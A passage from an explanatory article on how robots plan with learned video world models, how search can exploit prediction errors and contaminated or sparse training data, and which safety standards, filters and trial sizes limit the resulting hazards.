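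3. For each action $a$, the world model $P$ predicts the representation that would follow, given the arm's current state $s$. The planner scores the action by how far the prediction is from the goal, $\| P(a; s, z) - z_g \|_1$, where lower is better.
4. The planner draws new actions close to the best ones and scores those, for ten rounds in all.
5. The robot makes the chosen move, takes a new picture and starts again.

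The score depends only on how the predicted future ends, so a cup that floats into the gripper scores as high as one that the fingers lift.

*Cosmos Policy* describes a different way of planning, built on NVIDIA's video model Cosmos-Predict2. A policy proposes several two-second sequences of movement, and a second copy of the network predicts where each would lead and how likely it is to succeed. It makes 15 estimates per proposal and combines them, which reduces random noise but not an error that all 15 share. The robot then carries out the sequence rated most likely to succeed in full before it plans again.

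### Why a search finds the model's errors

Suppose a cup is out of reach, so no action can lift it, and each of 100 candidate actions has an independent 2 percent chance of a false predicted success. The chance that at least one looks successful is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

With only ten candidates, the chance would be 18 percent. Real candidates are not independent, because many are nearly the same, and that lowers the chance. But refinement raises it, because once a false success appears, the planner draws more candidates around it.

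A planner can also choose a false success when real ones are available. If 5 of the 100 actions would work and the model correctly predicts success for all of them, it will also wrongly predict success for about 2 of the other 95. A planner that picks at random among the predicted successes will fail a little over a quarter of the time.

Contaminated training data could raise that 2 percent. In the earlier ball example, a few unrecognized clips led the model to generate a hovering ball in about 1 of every 92 scenes that looked filmed. A set of 100 independent rollouts would include at least one hover about two-thirds of the time. Most tasks would not favor that rollout, but a planner trying to raise an object would choose it.

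Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured in simulation how further search affects a plan's success by executing the planner's current plan after every round. In one task, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. The plan succeeded on 56 percent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Of the problems that at least one plan had solved during the first 30 rounds, 52 percent were not solved by the plan at round 30. The predicted cost was almost useless for telling which plans would succeed.

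Seven of the study's 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved, but the other six lost at most 8 percent.

Tian and colleagues traced the door task's failures to bad training data. For the same action, the agent moved twice as far in the video frames as in the stored position labels. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss (its error on held-out data) looked normal. The planner then found oversized actions that exploited the mistake. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels raised success from 39 to 82 percent. The same fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 42 percent, on a smaller set of problems.

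So a data error that ordinary checks miss can ruin a planner. The size of the effect won't carry over to web video, because the label error affected the whole dataset and generated clips would probably be a small part of a web crawl.

Tian and colleagues also found a fix that doesn't require correcting the data. A small inverse dynamics model infers the total movement from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes any plan whose commands don't match that movement. This raised success on the door task to 76 percent. The method might not detect a floating cup, since the arm's predicted movement could match its commands while the cup rises by itself.

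More search can still help where the training data is good. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, tested this on a simulated block-pushing task, measuring regret on a scale where 0 is the best available action and 1 is a random one. When 5 percent of the training clips showed something other than the robot's default action, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut one model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. When only 0.5 percent of the clips did, the extra candidates made no useful difference, and regret stayed around 0.75.

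Developers can't tell these cases apart by how good the video looks. The 22 percent of decisions with the best picture quality had a regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest. Kim and colleagues did better with a score that combines the model's measured error with how well the training data covers each action. Decisions that passed on this score had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for those that didn't.

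### Gaps in the training data

Coverage is also the main rival explanation for failures that someone might blame on contamination. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter world model on recordings from 200 simulated tasks, including robot arms, mazes and arcade games. The recordings all came from simulators, so the model never trained on a clip from a video generator, and it still predicted impossible events. They sort its failures into three kinds:

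- Perceptual: the model gets the scene wrong before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may reconstruct the walls of a maze from its training data.
- Action-marginalized: the prediction barely depends on the action. The video looks fine but would look much the same whatever the robot did, so a planner has almost nothing to choose between.
- Scene-diverging: the predicted events become physically implausible as the rollout goes on. In Pong, for example, the ball teleports back into play after a point.

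Hansen and Wang predict these failures from three signals that a robot could compute while it runs. The signals are how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into a picture and encodes it again, how much the prediction still shifts in the later steps of noise removal, and how much predictions differ between random starting points. They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the quality of the model's rollouts.

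Better data reduced the errors. Simply sampling every task equally, so that long arcade recordings no longer dominated, improved predictions and made them depend more on the action. For ten unfamiliar tasks, Hansen and Wang also collected 50 new recordings each and fine-tuned the model on them together with recordings from ten familiar tasks. They then measured how well a planner performed on the unfamiliar tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

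| New recordings used for fine-tuning | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the model's error signal was high | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |

Recordings of random actions seem to have made planning worse, although with only three test episodes per task, this could easily be due to chance. The kind of data evidently matters as well as the amount.

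Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is inherently a coverage problem. That goes too far, because the attention flaw described earlier can make a basketball hover for reasons unrelated to coverage. They also tested only simulated tasks and one fairly small model.

A successful repair wouldn't show whether a coverage gap or contamination had caused a failure, since real footage of cups would help in both cases. The error signals might distinguish the two. Where the model has seen too little data, its predictions tend to disagree with each other. If generated clips of floating cups had filled the gap, the predictions might agree on the wrong answer, and the signals would stay low. Nobody seems to have tested this. If this is right, contamination would be harder to detect at run time than a lack of data.

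A developer who discards a lot of web video to avoid impossible clips could also leave gaps in coverage that cause the same kind of failure. On the ten unfamiliar tasks, Wan 2.1's video compressor reconstructed frames far more accurately than Hansen and Wang's own compressor did before fine-tuning, presumably because Wan 2.1's had trained on much more data.

### Results on real robots

Assran and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two labs, with ten trials per task in each. In the second lab, they compared it with a planner that used an earlier version of NVIDIA's Cosmos:

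| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, average of both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 50% | 0% |

Cosmos predicts video in much more detail and was so slow that the planner could try only 80 candidates per round instead of 800. Even then, each action took four minutes. The gap is therefore partly due to computing time.

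The reported problems are mundane. The gripper missed the rim of the cup or didn't open wide enough for the box. The model also had to work out directions from a single camera that often couldn't see the robot's base, so the team tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one.

Later tests found other weaknesses. In *FeelWorld* (2026), V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 40, 70 and 37.5 percent of attempts on three tasks, each tried 40 times, and a good visual match to the goal didn't guarantee stable contact. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) reports only 3 successes in 20 attempts when the robot had to move a cup out of the way before opening a drawer. A planner that only measures distance to the goal picture undervalues that kind of detour.

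The model in *Cosmos Policy* (2026) made an error that looks more like bad physics. When a two-armed robot was opening a ziploc bag, the model failed to predict that the gripper would lose its grip on the slider. The cause was probably missing data again, because the model had trained only on human demonstrations, where slips are rare. After further training on 648 recorded attempts, it predicted the slip, and planning raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points.

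Neither team appears to have traced any failure to pretraining video. For V-JEPA 2-AC, generated clips are an unlikely cause anyway, given the age of its web footage. The *Cosmos Policy* robot did better with video pretraining, despite any errors in the video. When the team left it out, the shirt-folding score fell by 18.7 points, and the robot moved so jerkily that the team stopped testing in case it damaged itself.

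### How a wrong prediction becomes a hazard

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a person controlling a robot as it handled an open bag of Skittles. When the person made the robot lift the closed end too quickly, the sweets spilled. With a learned safety filter switched on, the robot overrode the same command. But the filter relied on a world model to predict the spill. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that a world model's errors can carry over into the safety score that such a filter learns. If the model wrongly predicted that the sweets would stay in a tilted bag, the filter would have no basis for overriding the command.

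Contact force is harder to judge because a camera can't measure it. A hand around a cup can look the same whether it is gripping the cup firmly, touching it lightly or not touching it at all. In *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), a robot made a wiping motion just above a cloth, and a vision-only world model predicted that the cloth would move. A version that also used fingertip sensors predicted 29 percent less false motion on average. Its plans also did better on real tasks that involved contact, by up to 35 percent, though each task had only five trials.

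The vision-only model learned its dynamics from 124 demonstrations that Higuera and colleagues had recorded themselves, so its prediction that the cloth would move is another impossible prediction that can be explained without generated video. A robot that plans from such a prediction might stop short of the cloth. If it were reaching for a person's arm instead, the dangerous mistake would be the opposite one, pressing harder than the task needs.

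More worrying still, a world model can confidently predict a safe outcome when the robot is heading into danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car heading into a forbidden area that its training data didn't cover. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position. A home robot with the same fault could predict that its arm will miss a person's hand when the arm is about to hit it. The study's tests used blocks and a simulated car, so how often this would happen around people is unknown.

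Developers can also approve a bad policy if they test it in a faulty simulator, and the Interactive World Simulator already scored policies slightly too high on most of the tasks compared. Suppose a policy drops 4 loads in 100 on a real robot, but the simulator makes half of the slipping objects stick to the gripper. The policy will appear to drop only 2. If the developer compares 20 policies and ships the one with the best simulated score, that is also a search, and it favors policies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes.

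No public report appears to attribute a robot accident to generated training video. This is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Few robots outside laboratories plan with video models yet, and an investigator would need access to the training data, and ideally a second model trained without the suspect clips, to show that the clips caused an accident.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

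The most reliable protections work even if every prediction from the robot's model is wrong. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, requires a risk assessment and dedicated safety functions, including protective stops. When people share the robot's space, the installer can limit how hard it hits or presses. ISO/TS 15066, whose guidance went into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, suggests a maximum of 140 newtons for a hand caught against the robot and 65 newtons for a face.

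The installer can instead make the robot slow down or stop as someone approaches. The required distance depends on how fast the person walks and how long the robot takes to stop. At the usual assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 0.8 metres during a half-second stop, not counting the robot's own movement. A sensor that meets safety requirements has to measure the distance to the person, so a world model's prediction of where the person will be is not used.

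The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires that machines with self-evolving behavior not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct them at all times. An independent body must assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function. The manufacturer's technical file must describe the data and testing behind safety-related operations that depend on sensor data.

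These rules require independent assessment of learned systems that perform safety functions, so a planner that only chooses ordinary movements may not need it. Manufacturers can also argue over whether a network with fixed weights is "self-evolving". These gaps are tolerable if separate hardware limits what the planner can do. However, force limits mainly protect people from being hit or squeezed, and a robot can obey them and still drop a pan of hot oil.

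Stopping isn't always safe. An arm on a table can usually freeze safely, but a humanoid such as NEO may fall over if it loses power. ISO 10218 doesn't cover robots in the home, where ISO 13482 applies to personal care robots. Homes also have children, pets and stairs, and no installer checks the layout before the robot starts work.

### Uncertainty checks and real trials

An uncertainty check makes a robot act more cautiously in situations where its learned model may be unreliable. Because the check still uses that model, it is less independent than a force limit. Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next state and treated strong disagreement between them as a sign of danger. They used held-out recordings to set the disagreement threshold so that most familiar movements would pass. If a proposed movement could lead to a known failure or an unfamiliar situation, a fallback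 policy took over.

In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three, the robot failed 41 percent of the time without a filter. A filter with no uncertainty check, which treated the world model's predictions as reliable, reduced this to 30 percent, and the uncertainty-aware filter reduced it to 20 percent. The uncertainty-aware filter also made the robot more cautious, and 8 percent of attempts ran out of time, compared with 1 percent for the other two. Seo and colleagues also used this filter on a real arm playing Jenga, where the tower collapsed less often than with the filter that had no uncertainty check.

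A prediction can be wrong even when the situation is familiar. Physically impossible video in the training data could cause such errors by leading every network in an ensemble to predict the same false motion. If developers set the threshold for flagging abnormal predictions using held-out recordings from the same contaminated data, a floating cup will pass as normal.

*When World Models Lie* describes a filter that avoids part of this problem. It compares each prediction with what the robot then observes and makes the robot act more cautiously as the errors grow. This should work whatever caused the errors, but the filter can respond only after a wrong prediction, which is too late if the robot's first mistake is to drop a pan.

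Trials on real robots test the whole system at once, including errors that nobody has thought of. These trials need to be much larger than those in most research papers. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, a developer needs 299 trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. Retraining the model on a new crawl can change its errors, so the developer would have to run the trials again.
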